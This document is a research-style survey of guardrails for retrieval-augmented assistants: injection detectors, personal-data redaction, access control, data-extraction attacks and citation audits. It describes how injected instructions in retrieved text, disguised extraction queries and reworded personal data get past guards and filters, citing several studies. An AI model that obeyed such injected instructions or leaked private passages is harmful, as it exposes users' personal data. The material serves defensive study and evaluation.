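A guard can judge a passage alone or together with other text, such as the user's question. The extra text might improve the guard's verdicts, but it can also make them worse. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful requests, each judged once alone and once with five related passages from Wikipedia. The passages were harmless, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. On average, 10.9% of verdicts changed, ranging from 3% to 24% across the guards. When the guards judged answers to these requests, adding the passages to the request changed 8.4% of verdicts.

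Most of the changes made a correct verdict wrong (72% for requests, and 64% in a sample of 150 answers that the researchers checked by hand). One passage was enough to cause much of the effect, and randomly chosen passages caused it too.

The harmless text seems to have made whatever came with it look safer. She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests from collections designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. About 14% of verdicts changed, but this time two thirds of the changes were corrections, in which the guard stopped objecting to a harmless request. The added passages had made the guards more likely to answer "safe", which reduces false alarms on harmless requests but lets more harmful ones through.

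Two attempted remedies achieved little. Having the larger of two OpenAI models reason for longer reduced the changes to verdicts by about half a percentage point for requests and 1.5 points for answers. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced the changes for requests in three of the five guards. However, for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were errors.

She and her colleagues tested guards against harmful content, such as requests for dangerous instructions, but did not test injection detectors. Their result still matters for where an operator puts a guard. A guard that judges the user's question should receive it before the software adds passages, because a check on the assembled context may miss a request that the guard would have blocked if it had seen the request alone.

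Including the user's question can help detect injection, because the same sentence can be harmless in one setting and hostile in another. A command to delete files belongs in a software manual but is suspicious in a news article that the assistant fetched to answer a question about an election. Rai therefore trained a small model of about half a billion parameters to judge the question and the retrieved text together. On 659 test cases, it caught 99.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless cases. The best of the other detectors, a public classifier from Protect AI, caught 88.8% and wrongly flagged 7.0%.

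The gap was wider on 120 pairs of cases in which the same sentence was harmless in one case and an attack in the other. Rai's model judged both cases correctly in 75% of the pairs, compared with 54% for the Protect AI classifier and 17.5% for pattern matching. But the question contributed less than these results suggest. When Rai removed it from the 659 cases, the model still caught 98.7% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 3.8%. When Rai paired the retrieved text with somebody else's question, the false positive rate rose to 8.5%. An ambiguous or badly worded question might have a similar effect, although Rai didn't test this.

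These conditions favour Rai's detector. One language model wrote both the training and the test data, and another checked the labels, so the detector may have learned patterns in the first model's writing. Each check also takes 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, mostly because the detector generates a short explanation before its verdict. Rai had aimed for less than 0.1 seconds.

Prompt Guard shows how much a detector's results depend on the documents it screens. Its first version wrongly flagged 69% of harmless cases in Rai's test, while its second version raised no false alarms in Yin and colleagues' test. The change of version may explain part of the difference. But Rai's harmless texts included manuals and how-to guides, which are full of commands to the reader, while product descriptions contain few. A shop whose knowledge base holds assembly instructions can expect more false alarms than one that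 stores only prices and policies. It can measure the rate in advance by running the detector on its own documents.

### Attackers who adapt, and models that resist

Neither Rai nor Yin and colleagues let an attacker study the trained detector and try again, so their high scores are weak evidence of how well the detectors would stop a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that attackers could get past most of the published defences it examined by adapting to them, including many that had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original tests.

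Injections that a detector misses reach the model, so the model's own resistance also matters. Developers report it in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. These tests do include adaptive attackers. Anthropic tests several kinds of agent against them. It also uses outside red teams to attack the model and runs a live bug bounty, which pays people who find a successful attack.

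Reported attack success rates fell sharply during 2026. In February, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in a test of agents that operate a computer. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. In June, Digital Applied (2026) reported a much lower rate from the card for Claude Fable 5. With 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. The tests cover different tasks, so the drop from February to June doesn't measure the improvement exactly.

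The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This result is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to establish immunity. Even if they were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of up to 2.3% would be compatible with seeing none succeed. Some attacks did succeed in a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, where the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

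TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct injection attacks in OpenAI's tests in August 2026. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack through self-play. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. TechRepublic adds that these rates apply to OpenAI's test environments and don't give the probability of a breach in a real product.

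Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for putting a reassuring headline above its report that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection. Anthropic highlighted that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's test, but the same card places the model between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. Whether Mythos 5 was an improvement therefore depends on the test and the older model used for comparison.

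Anthropic has since tested a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.1, for resistance to injection. An operator who switches to a newer model can't assume it will resist injection better than the old one, and needs to repeat the tests with the shop's own tools and documents.

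## Removing personal data: redaction after the answer and before the model reads

An injected instruction that gets past both the detector and the model can leak only data that the model has received or can fetch. Redaction reduces what can leak. In the imaginary shop, redaction would replace the name and phone number in passage 2 with placeholders, either before the model processes the passage or in the finished answer. Both methods rely on software that recognises personal data in ordinary writing.

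### How software recognises personal data

Some personal data has a fixed form, so software can find it by matching patterns. A payment card number usually has 16 digits. Order numbers may have 16 digits too, so a good detector also tests the checksum, a digit that the card issuer calculates from the others. The software uses the standard method, the Luhn algorithm, which doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. The digits of a valid card number then add up to a multiple of 10. One random number in ten passes, so the test removes about 90% of false alarms from order numbers. But a card number with one mistyped digit always fails, so a detector that requires a valid checksum leaves it in the text. Only 16 single-digit corrections would make that number valid, and one of them gives the real card number.

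Names have no checksum, so software finds them with named-entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled text marks the words that refer to people, places or organisations. The model uses the surrounding words as well as the name itself, so it can often distinguish a customer called Rose from the flower.

Presidio, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, combines the two methods. According to Microsoft, its analyser runs a set of recognisers over the text, each of which looks for certain kinds of data, and an anonymiser then deletes, replaces or encrypts each match. Operators can add their own recognisers and list terms that Presidio should always or never treat as personal. Each match has a confidence score, and operators can set a minimum. *Hardening x402* (2026) warns that these scores aren't probabilities, so a minimum of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten matches are right. Pattern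 recognisers give fixed scores of 0.85 or 1.0, depending on the checksum, while scores for names come from the language software.

A language model can also do the whole job if the operator prompts it to list the personal data in a text. It handles misspellings and unusual phrasing better, but it is slower and sometimes returns a list that other software can't process.

### Recall falls on messy text

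As with injection detectors, recall is the share of the personal data that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are correct. A detector with low recall leaves personal data in the text, and one with low precision removes harmless words and numbers.

In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) measured both on 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones, which included typos, abbreviations, chat language and sentences without punctuation. They tested Presidio; spaCy, the name-recognition software Presidio uses by default; and Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight language model. They scored each detector only on the kinds of data it fully supports, which for spaCy meant people and locations.

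| Detector | Precision, tidy | Recall, tidy | Precision, messy | Recall, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 67.8% | 85.3% | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| Presidio | 75.5% | 89.3% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.5% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 78.7% |

Messy text barely affected precision but lowered recall by 11 to 15 percentage points. Presidio still found every US social security number and IP address, because their format stays the same in messy text. It missed email addresses with "at" and "dot" written out, phone numbers with extensions, and card numbers with unusual spacing. All three detectors found fewer than half of the locations in messy text. Real places would probably have been easier to find, since the researchers used software that invents town names, such as "Salaston", which could not have been in any detector's training data.

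Zafar and Nowaczyk overstate the danger for redaction by treating every miss as exposed data. Qwen often labelled card numbers as social security numbers and included the town in the street address. The test counts both as misses, although a redactor would still have removed the text. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) accounts for this by also reporting results that ignore the label and count only whether Presidio masked the text. In another respect, Zafar and Nowaczyk's scoring is generous, because it counts any overlap as a find. A detector that marks half of an address gets full credit, although the other half would stay in the answer.

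Scores also vary widely between tests. Presidio's F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.82 on Zafar and Nowaczyk's tidy text. In *PIIBench* (2026), Presidio scored only 0.14 but still ranked first among eight systems. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages, with 51 kinds of personal data. Presidio scored 0.20, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the five, scored 0.64. An operator therefore can't assume that a published score will hold for the shop's own tickets.

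Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive data, such as religion, health, sexual orientation and criminal offences, while Claude found 77%. Health conditions have no fixed format to match, so detecting them depends on the meaning of the sentence. Presidio also found only 2% of partial identifiers, such as an initial with a surname or the last four digits of an account number, compared with Claude's 84%. Vats and colleagues caution that their artificial records may state sensitive facts more plainly than real ones do, which would inflate the language models' scores.

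Redactors can also remove too much. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Presidio's recall was about 75% but its precision was only 25%, so three of every four items it flagged were not personal data. Dates are a common cause of false alarms. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's test, Presidio marked plain numbers such as "6574" as dates. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports that dates caused 44.5% of the false alarms from OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model built for redaction. If the shop's redactor removed "30 days" from the refund policy, the agent could not answer the kettle question.

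### From single items to whole answers

Recall is measured per item, but missing even one item leaves personal data in the answer. Suppose a redactor has 95% recall, an answer contains four items of personal data, and the errors are independent. The chance of removing all four is 0.95⁴, or 81%, so about one such answer in five still exposes something. With Presidio's 78% recall on messy text, the chance falls to 37%. A redactor would need 99.75% recall to remove every item from 99% of four-item answers.

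In practice, redaction errors cluster. If a ticket gives every phone number with an extension, a redactor that misses one will probably miss them all. At the same average recall, clustering leaves more answers fully redacted, up to 95% in this example, but each answer with a miss exposes more personal data.

### What a filter on the answer misses

Even a redactor that catches every name and number can leave a person identifiable. In a town of 20,000 adults where one in 500 is a dentist and one in 40 was born abroad, there are 40 dentists, and about one of them was born abroad if the two facts are unrelated. An answer that mentions a foreign-born dentist in that town has probably identified someone without naming them. Vats and colleagues put details such as city, nationality and job title in their lowest tier of sensitivity because they identify people only in combination. A filter that checks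 each item separately would let them all through, but one that removed every city and job title would ruin many harmless answers.

An attacker can also inject an instruction that makes the model rewrite personal data in a form that no pattern covers. Presidio missed even written-out email addresses that ordinary people might type.

Other secrets, like the takeover plans and passwords that EchoLeak could have exposed, aren't personal data. *SurrogateShield* (2026) found 32 API keys, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves to each other, in a test set of 1,124 queries. API keys were outside Presidio's detection scope in that test, though some commercial filters cover them. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* recommends masking most personal data but blocking output that contains passwords or private keys. A takeover plan is harder to catch because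 it has no fixed form.

Data can also leave an agent by routes other than the displayed answer. In the shop, a filter on the answer runs too late to stop the reply on the outsider's ticket. AWS adds messages to other agents, logs and the agent's memory to the list of routes, and recommends passing all of these through the same filter. Its own memory service removes personal data from long-term records by default, but keeps the original text in its short-term store. Unless the developer filters what goes in, a phone number can stay in the short-term store after the filter has removed it from the answer. AWS also recommends logging what type of data the filter found and where it was going, since a sudden rise in findings may be a sign of an attack.

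Filtering tool calls can remove personal data that the tool needs. If the shop's assistant could book a courier, it would need to pass on the customer's phone number, and a filter that removed every phone number would stop the delivery.

### The same number for two people

If the customer in passage 2 asks the assistant which phone number the shop has for her, a correct answer contains the number. Giving the same number to the kettle buyer is a leak. The two answers could be identical, so a filter that examines only the text can't allow one and block the other.

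Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, describe the same difficulty for whole passages. A good answer and a leak may resemble their shared source equally closely, and in their view the difference lies in the user's intent. For the phone number, the shop can check who is logged in and whose number it is, so it doesn't have to guess intent.

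Access control at retrieval does this. The shop stores each passage with a record of who may see it, and the application restricts the search to passages the current user may see before the retriever ranks them. The application has to take the user's identity from the login, because anyone could claim in the conversation to be the customer in passage 2. Search databases already support such restrictions. *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2026) used one in its experiments to limit each search to a single document. Passage 2 never enters the kettle buyer's context, so no wording of the question can make the model reveal it.

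Access control doesn't replace redaction, because it usually works on whole passages. A customer may be entitled to see her own ticket but not the private phone number of the engineer mentioned in it. Access control also doesn't stop an attacker who works through an entitled user. Copilot searched only material that the employee could open, but the EchoLeak attack still sent it to an outsider through an image URL.

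### How much an attacker can extract

Some collections are open to every user in small portions, but nobody should be able to copy them wholesale. A company might sell answers from a medical reference work, and an attacker can send many questions and collect the passages that the model reproduces. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six published attacks of this kind on fourteen models, with 200 queries per attack. The four collections held scientific, medical and financial texts and emails from the energy company Enron. Six of the models were tested on all four collections, and the other eight only on the medical one.

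The researchers counted how many different passages the attacker obtained with 200 queries, as a share of the maximum possible. The retriever returned five passages per query, so the maximum was 1,000. The most successful attack, PoR, recovered 88.3% of this maximum from the Enron emails when the model was Gemini-3-flash. That is only about 880 of the collection's 577,401 emails, but they came out almost word for word, and more queries would have yielded more. In a longer test, PoR's coverage rose from 30% after 500 queries to 82% after 5,000.

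With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, the same attack on the same emails recovered only 6.8%, but a different attack, RAG-Thief, recovered 64.4%, so the low figure doesn't make DeepSeek-V3 a safe choice. The table gives both attacks' results on the Enron emails, averaged over three versions of the retrieval system.

| Model | PoR | RAG-Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 88.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.2% | 3.3% |
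| o4-mini | 73.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 70.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 46.2% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 64.4% |

An attacker who tried both attacks would have recovered at least 64% from every model. Testing only one attack could have led an operator to choose DeepSeek-V3 for its security.

Zhang and colleagues explain these differences by splitting each attack into two parts. One part makes the retriever return as many new passages as possible, and the other gets the model to reproduce them. Total leakage is roughly the product of the two success rates. Against Gemini-3-flash, PoR's queries retrieved 88.4% of the possible passages and the model reproduced retrieved text every time, which predicts leakage of 88.4%, almost exactly the measured figure. Against DeepSeek-V3, the queries still retrieved 75.4%, but the model reproduced retrieved text only 12.0% of the time, which predicts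 leakage of 9.0%, somewhat above the measured 6.8%. Most of the difference in leakage between the two models came from how often they reproduced the retrieved text.

Models that scored higher on a standard instruction-following test also tended to leak more. The correlation was 0.58, so instruction-following accounts for about a third of the variation in leakage between models. Operators want a model that follows instructions well, but the attacker in these tests is a user giving instructions.

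In tests on the financial texts with DeepSeek-V3, using a language model to screen questions for attempts to extract data reduced leakage to below 1% for five of the six attacks and to 2% for the sixth. The screening relied on attackers asking openly for the text. When the researchers disguised the request as an ordinary task, leakage rose to as much as 59.6% with the screening still on. A second filter, which blocked answers that closely resembled the retrieved passages, reduced the highest figure to 30.0%.

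Xie and colleagues propose a different check, which adds random strings to the retrieved passages and stops the answer if one of them appears in it, since a legitimate answer wouldn't need to include them. An attacker could tell the model to leave the strings out, so the system also runs the model a second time, asking it to output the strings, and treats their absence as a sign of tampering. This check can detect copying, but it would miss another customer's phone number if the model mentioned it in a sentence of its own. Xie and colleagues also advise against putting the most confidential material in any retrieval system.

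### Faithful answers and leakage

Developers usually want answers to be faithful, meaning that the retrieved passages support what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues found that more faithful systems also tended to leak more, and concluded that modules which improve faithfulness can increase leakage. A plausible reason is that a model keeping close to its sources is less likely to invent things but more likely to repeat private details word for word.

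The clearest example in their data is a summariser module, which lowered both leakage and faithfulness. It extracts the parts of each passage that are relevant to the question, so the answering model never receives the rest. With Gemma-3-27B on the scientific texts, adding the summariser cut leakage from 20.2% to 0.9%. But faithfulness, as judged by a language model, fell from 86.4% to 41.4%, a serious loss for an assistant that people rely on for facts.

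The evidence that raising faithfulness causes leakage is weaker. Zhang and colleagues also tested a reranker and a rewriter, which turns the user's question into several searches. Across six models and three collections, adding one of these modules raised faithfulness in only 5 of 36 comparisons, and leakage rose in two of those five. The link they report is a correlation across whole systems, and the choice of model may account for much of it. They found no similar link between leakage and how relevant or detailed the answers were, so an assistant can be useful without copying its sources, although having to cite a source for each claim may lead it to stay close to their wording.

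### SD-RAG: redacting passages before they meet the question

If an operator tells a model to keep certain details private, the model can still reveal them, because its context contains both the details and the user's question, which may include an instruction to ignore the operator's. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) avoids this combination with a "prompt sanitisation principle", under which a model's prompt must not contain both unfiltered data from the database and unfiltered input from the user if its output goes straight to someone untrusted.

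Their system therefore uses a language model twice. The first call receives the retrieved passages and the privacy rules, without the question, and redacts the passages. The second receives the redacted passages and the question, and writes the answer. A malicious question can still take over the second call, but that call never receives the original text and so cannot reveal it.

The operator writes the rules in ordinary language, for example to hide the names of patients. Such rules can cover cases that no list of data types would, and the operator can change them without reprocessing the whole collection. Software uses embeddings to attach each rule to the passages most similar to it. When someone asks a question, the software gathers the rules attached to the retrieved passages and passes the highest-ranked ones to the redactor. If the ranking leaves out a relevant rule, the redactor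 can't apply it, and the personal data stays in the text.

The redactor works in one of two modes. In extractive mode, the model lists the sensitive words over several rounds, and software replaces them all with placeholders at the end. The model reads the original text in every round because placeholders from earlier rounds caused mistakes. In paraphrasing mode, the model rewrites the text in rounds, each time revising the previous result to satisfy a few more rules. For example, "Dr Smith prescribed 5 mg" might become "a doctor prescribed a low dose".

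Al Masoud and colleagues tested both modes on 20 artificial articles with two small open-weight models. The baseline put the rules, the original passages and the question into a single prompt. The privacy score is the average share of relevant rules that an answer complied with. Completeness measures how much of the harmless information in a model answer also appeared in the system's answer. The attack was one simple handwritten injection in the question.

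| Method | Privacy, no attack | Privacy, attack | Completeness, no attack | Completeness, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Extractive | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Extractive redaction scored 58 percentage points higher on privacy than rules in the prompt under attack. It scored 32 points higher without an attack, because the models often broke the rules without being asked to. But completeness fell about 13%, from 0.69 to 0.60. Extractive redaction also took longest, although the researchers describe the delay as modest.

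The privacy score of 0.83 means that even the best method broke about one rule in six without any attack. The true rate of violations may be higher, because the test checked for particular words from the original text, and an answer can reveal a secret in different words. Larger models would probably redact more accurately, but Al Masoud and colleagues didn't test any.

The design also assumes that the stored documents contain no injected instructions. That may be true for a small organisation where only trusted staff can add documents, but not for the shop. The redactor has to process passage 3, which was written by a stranger who could have included an instruction to leave passage 2 unredacted. The sanitisation principle separates the user's input from the data, but in an indirect injection the attack is in the data. An operator could reduce this risk by redacting each passage in a separate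 call, so that passage 3 can't affect the redaction of passage 2. This would require more calls, and the redactor would miss details that identify someone only when two passages are combined.

Al Masoud and colleagues also point out that removing names after retrieval can still reveal whom a record is about. Suppose a police database has a rule to hide the names of people who committed minor offences, and a user asks what offence John Doe committed. The retriever searches the original text, so it finds the right record. The redactor removes the name, and the assistant answers that a man didn't pay for parking. If the user knows there is only one John Doe in the database, the answer reveals his offence. Access control would prevent this by keeping the record out of the search.

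### Choosing where to redact

| | Redacting the answer | Redacting the passages |
|---|---|---|
| What an injected instruction can reach | All the original text, in any form that gets past the filter | Only what the redactor missed |
| Tool calls, memory and logs | Each needs its own filter | Covered, except for data that tools fetch later |
| Personal data from the user's question or the model's training | Covered | Not covered |
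| Effect on the answer | The model can use every detail, and the reader loses some | The model may lack a detail it needs |
| Extra work | One check of a short text | A check of every retrieved passage |

Redacting private data from retrieved passages before the model reads them is stronger protection than filtering the answer, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves afterwards. An answer filter is still worth adding because it can catch what the first redactor missed, but it will catch less if both use the same detector. For example, if Presidio misses a phone number in a passage because of its format, it will probably miss it again in the answer.

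Operators can also redact the stored documents in advance, which saves work on every request. Bodea and colleagues compared this with redacting the finished answer, using 800 news articles, Enron emails and court cases. They found that where redaction happens can significantly affect both privacy and usefulness. Replacing personal data with labels such as "person" generally preserved usefulness better than replacing it with substitutes invented by a language model. But they fixed in advance which document each search would return, so their test doesn't show whether redaction makes documents harder to find. *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) measured this, and suggests that aggressive rewriting can change which documents a search returns. Redacting in advance also gives every user the same version, so the customer in passage 2 couldn't get her own number from it.

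Reversible placeholders could give her the number without showing it to the model. Presidio can restore data that it has encrypted, so the shop could replace each phone number with a code before the model processes the passage, and restore the number in the answer only if it belongs to the logged-in customer. The model could write that the shop will call her on that number without having received it. This works as long as the answer doesn't depend on the number itself. If she asked whether the shop had her old number or her new one, the model couldn't compare them, so ordinary software would have to. Anyone checking the citations would also need to know whether to compare the answer with the original ticket or the redacted copy.

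## Do cited sources support the claims? An audit of research agents

The third common guardrail requires the model to cite a source for each claim. In the imaginary shop, the kettle buyer could follow a citation to the refund policy and check that she has 30 days. If the citation led to a stranger's ticket instead, she would know that the claim may not be shop policy. This only works if the cited source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a May 2026 audit of 14 models, found that links nearly always worked but that the linked pages often didn't contain the facts they were cited for.

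### Five possible guarantees

A reader might take a citation to guarantee any of five things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Possible guarantee | Who or what can check it | How it could fail in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists and the system retrieved it | A program, exactly, using the log of retrieved passages | The model cites a policy that the shop never wrote |
| The quoted words are in the source | A program, exactly, by searching the source | The model quotes "60 days" from a policy that says 30 |
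| The source supports the claim | A person or a language model, with some errors | The model cites the refund policy for a claim about repairs |
| The model used the source | Experiments on the model | The model answers from its training and attaches a matching passage |
| The claim is true | Evidence from outside the system, which no citation rule supplies | The cited ticket misstates the policy |

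A stronger guarantee doesn't always include the weaker ones. A claim can be true even if the cited passage doesn't support it, and even if the passage does, the model may have taken the claim from somewhere else.

Current models rarely invent sources. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that 1% to 2% of cited links were made up. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports no invented references from five research agents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The shop can eliminate the problem by having the model cite passage numbers and using code to build the links, as described for EchoLeak.

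### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually measure support with two rates. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources together fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to this support. In April 2023, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* reported both rates for four search engines, using human judges. According to Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. In May 2023, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* introduced the ALCE benchmark, which replaced the human judges with a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Most later work builds on ALCE's versions of the two rates.

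*Wyvern* (2026) gives the formulas. Suppose an answer makes *N* claims, and claim *c* cites a set of sources *R*. Let *f*(*c*, *R*) be 1 if those sources jointly support the claim and 0 otherwise. Then:

citation recall = (sum of *f*(*c*, *R*) over all claims) / *N*

A citation *r* counts towards precision if *f*(*c*, *R*) = 1 and at least one of these conditions holds: *r* alone supports the claim, or the remaining sources don't support it. Precision is the number of such citations divided by the total number of citations.

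For example, suppose the shop also retrieves a delivery record, passage 4, which shows that the kettle arrived 21 days ago. The assistant makes four claims:

| Claim | Cited passages | Do they support it? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop gives full refunds within 30 days of delivery | 1 and 2 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| You have nine days left | 1 and 4 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The money will arrive within five working days | 1 | No | 0 of 1 |
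| You can return the kettle to any branch | None | No | None to count |

Citation recall is 2/4, or 50%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. Passage 2, the old ticket, doesn't count because it doesn't state the rule and the policy supports the first claim without it. Passages 1 and 4 count for the second claim because the calculation needs both the time limit and the delivery date.

A model can raise its citation recall by leaving out claims that are hard to source, and its citation precision by citing less. The rates also depend on who or what judges support. ALCE's automatic judge agreed with people 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. About a third of its "irrelevant" labels were wrong because its model could not recognise partial support.

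Different tests also share the same name. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a citation counts towards precision if the source supports some key points of the claim. Under that rule, a citation to the refund policy would count even if the sentence gave the correct 30-day limit but added an invented payment date. An operator comparing two products needs to know which rule produced each score.

### What exact quotes secure

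Some interfaces point to the exact words in a source. Anthropic's Citations API, for example, returns answers with structured references that give character positions in the source documents. The developer's application can then copy the quote from the document itself, so the model cannot misquote it. This secures the first two guarantees and saves the reader from searching a long page for the relevant sentence. But the model still chooses which words to cite and writes the claim beside them.

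In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often exact quotes are enough to support a claim. They gave 14 models 222 questions about four US medical guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each question, they gave every model the same retrieved sections and told it to attach a word-for-word quote to each clinical claim. A program searched for the quotes in the guidelines, allowing for small formatting differences and omissions marked by an ellipsis. A language model then judged whether the quotes alone supported the whole claim. Its verdicts on 70 cases agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

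| Model | Claims with a verified quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | Claims supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The quote usually covered only part of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quote gave only the drug, dose and purpose. For the last column, a language model searched the retrieved sections for the missing evidence and usually found it. Opus 5's main fault was therefore quoting too little, which is less serious than inventing facts, although a doctor who saw only the quote couldn't tell which had happened.

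Longer sentences were less well supported, but length explains only part of the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, because Opus 5 scored lower on short, medium and long sentences alike. Telling the models that quotes must support every point in a sentence improved most scores but didn't close the gap.

Even an exact quote can mislead when taken out of context. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, checked extracts that two research systems had copied from web pages. Because of missing context, the full page did not support 3.8% of one system's extracts and 6.4% of the other's as they stood.

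### Working links, missing facts

Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC tested research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with links. They used 130 queries from two public collections. Software extracted each link and the sentences that cited it, and fetched the page. The link test checked whether the page loaded. A language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and supported its facts, numbers and dates.

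| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Factual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

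All eleven frontier models cited working links at least 94% of the time and relevant pages more than 80% of the time, but the pages supported the claims only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would probably think the citations were more reliable than they were.

The comparison may rest on fewer queries than the total of 130 suggests. The paper lists how often each model produced a report with valid citations, and rates such as 83.3%, 96.7% and 16.7% are possible with 30 queries per model but not with 130.

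Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls for two of the models. Factual support fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The paper's headline drop of 42% is the average of the two models' declines of 62 and 22 percentage points.

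Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model has more chances to mix up facts when it combines more pages. Hirsch and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In the three systems they studied, components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, while a component that summarised all the results of a search at once made mistakes in 62%. But the components also used different language models, so the number of documents may not be the only cause.

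The direction of the decline is more certain than its size. The scores at two tool calls could be based on as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Opus 4.6. A third of GPT-5.4's decline occurs between 100 and 150 calls, although its score barely changed between 50 and 100. More searching may also lead to longer reports with more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

### How strict was the test?

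Several features of the audit lower its scores. The judge gave a claim 0 if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it, or left the judge uncertain. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, but some of the other 52.3% of its claims may be true.

The audit also tested each citation separately, so two pages that support a claim only together would both fail. In the kettle example, a strict judge would pass only one of the five citations, the policy cited for the 30-day rule. The answer would score 20% under the audit's rule, 50% on citation recall and 60% on citation precision.

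The software applied a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no link of their own. This matches how models often cite, but it can test a page against a sentence that the link wasn't meant to cover. The relevance test used only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. The paper describes no such limit for the factual test. If there was one, the test would have treated evidence further down the page as missing.

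A language model can also make the opposite error and accept a page because it covers the right topic. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested this with real citations from US court documents. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the errors. They caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs when Verma changed only the page number within the same case.

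The effect on an audit can be large. Suppose a judge catches a share *r* of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects a share *f* of supported ones. If the true support rate is *s*, the measured rate is:

*m* = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)

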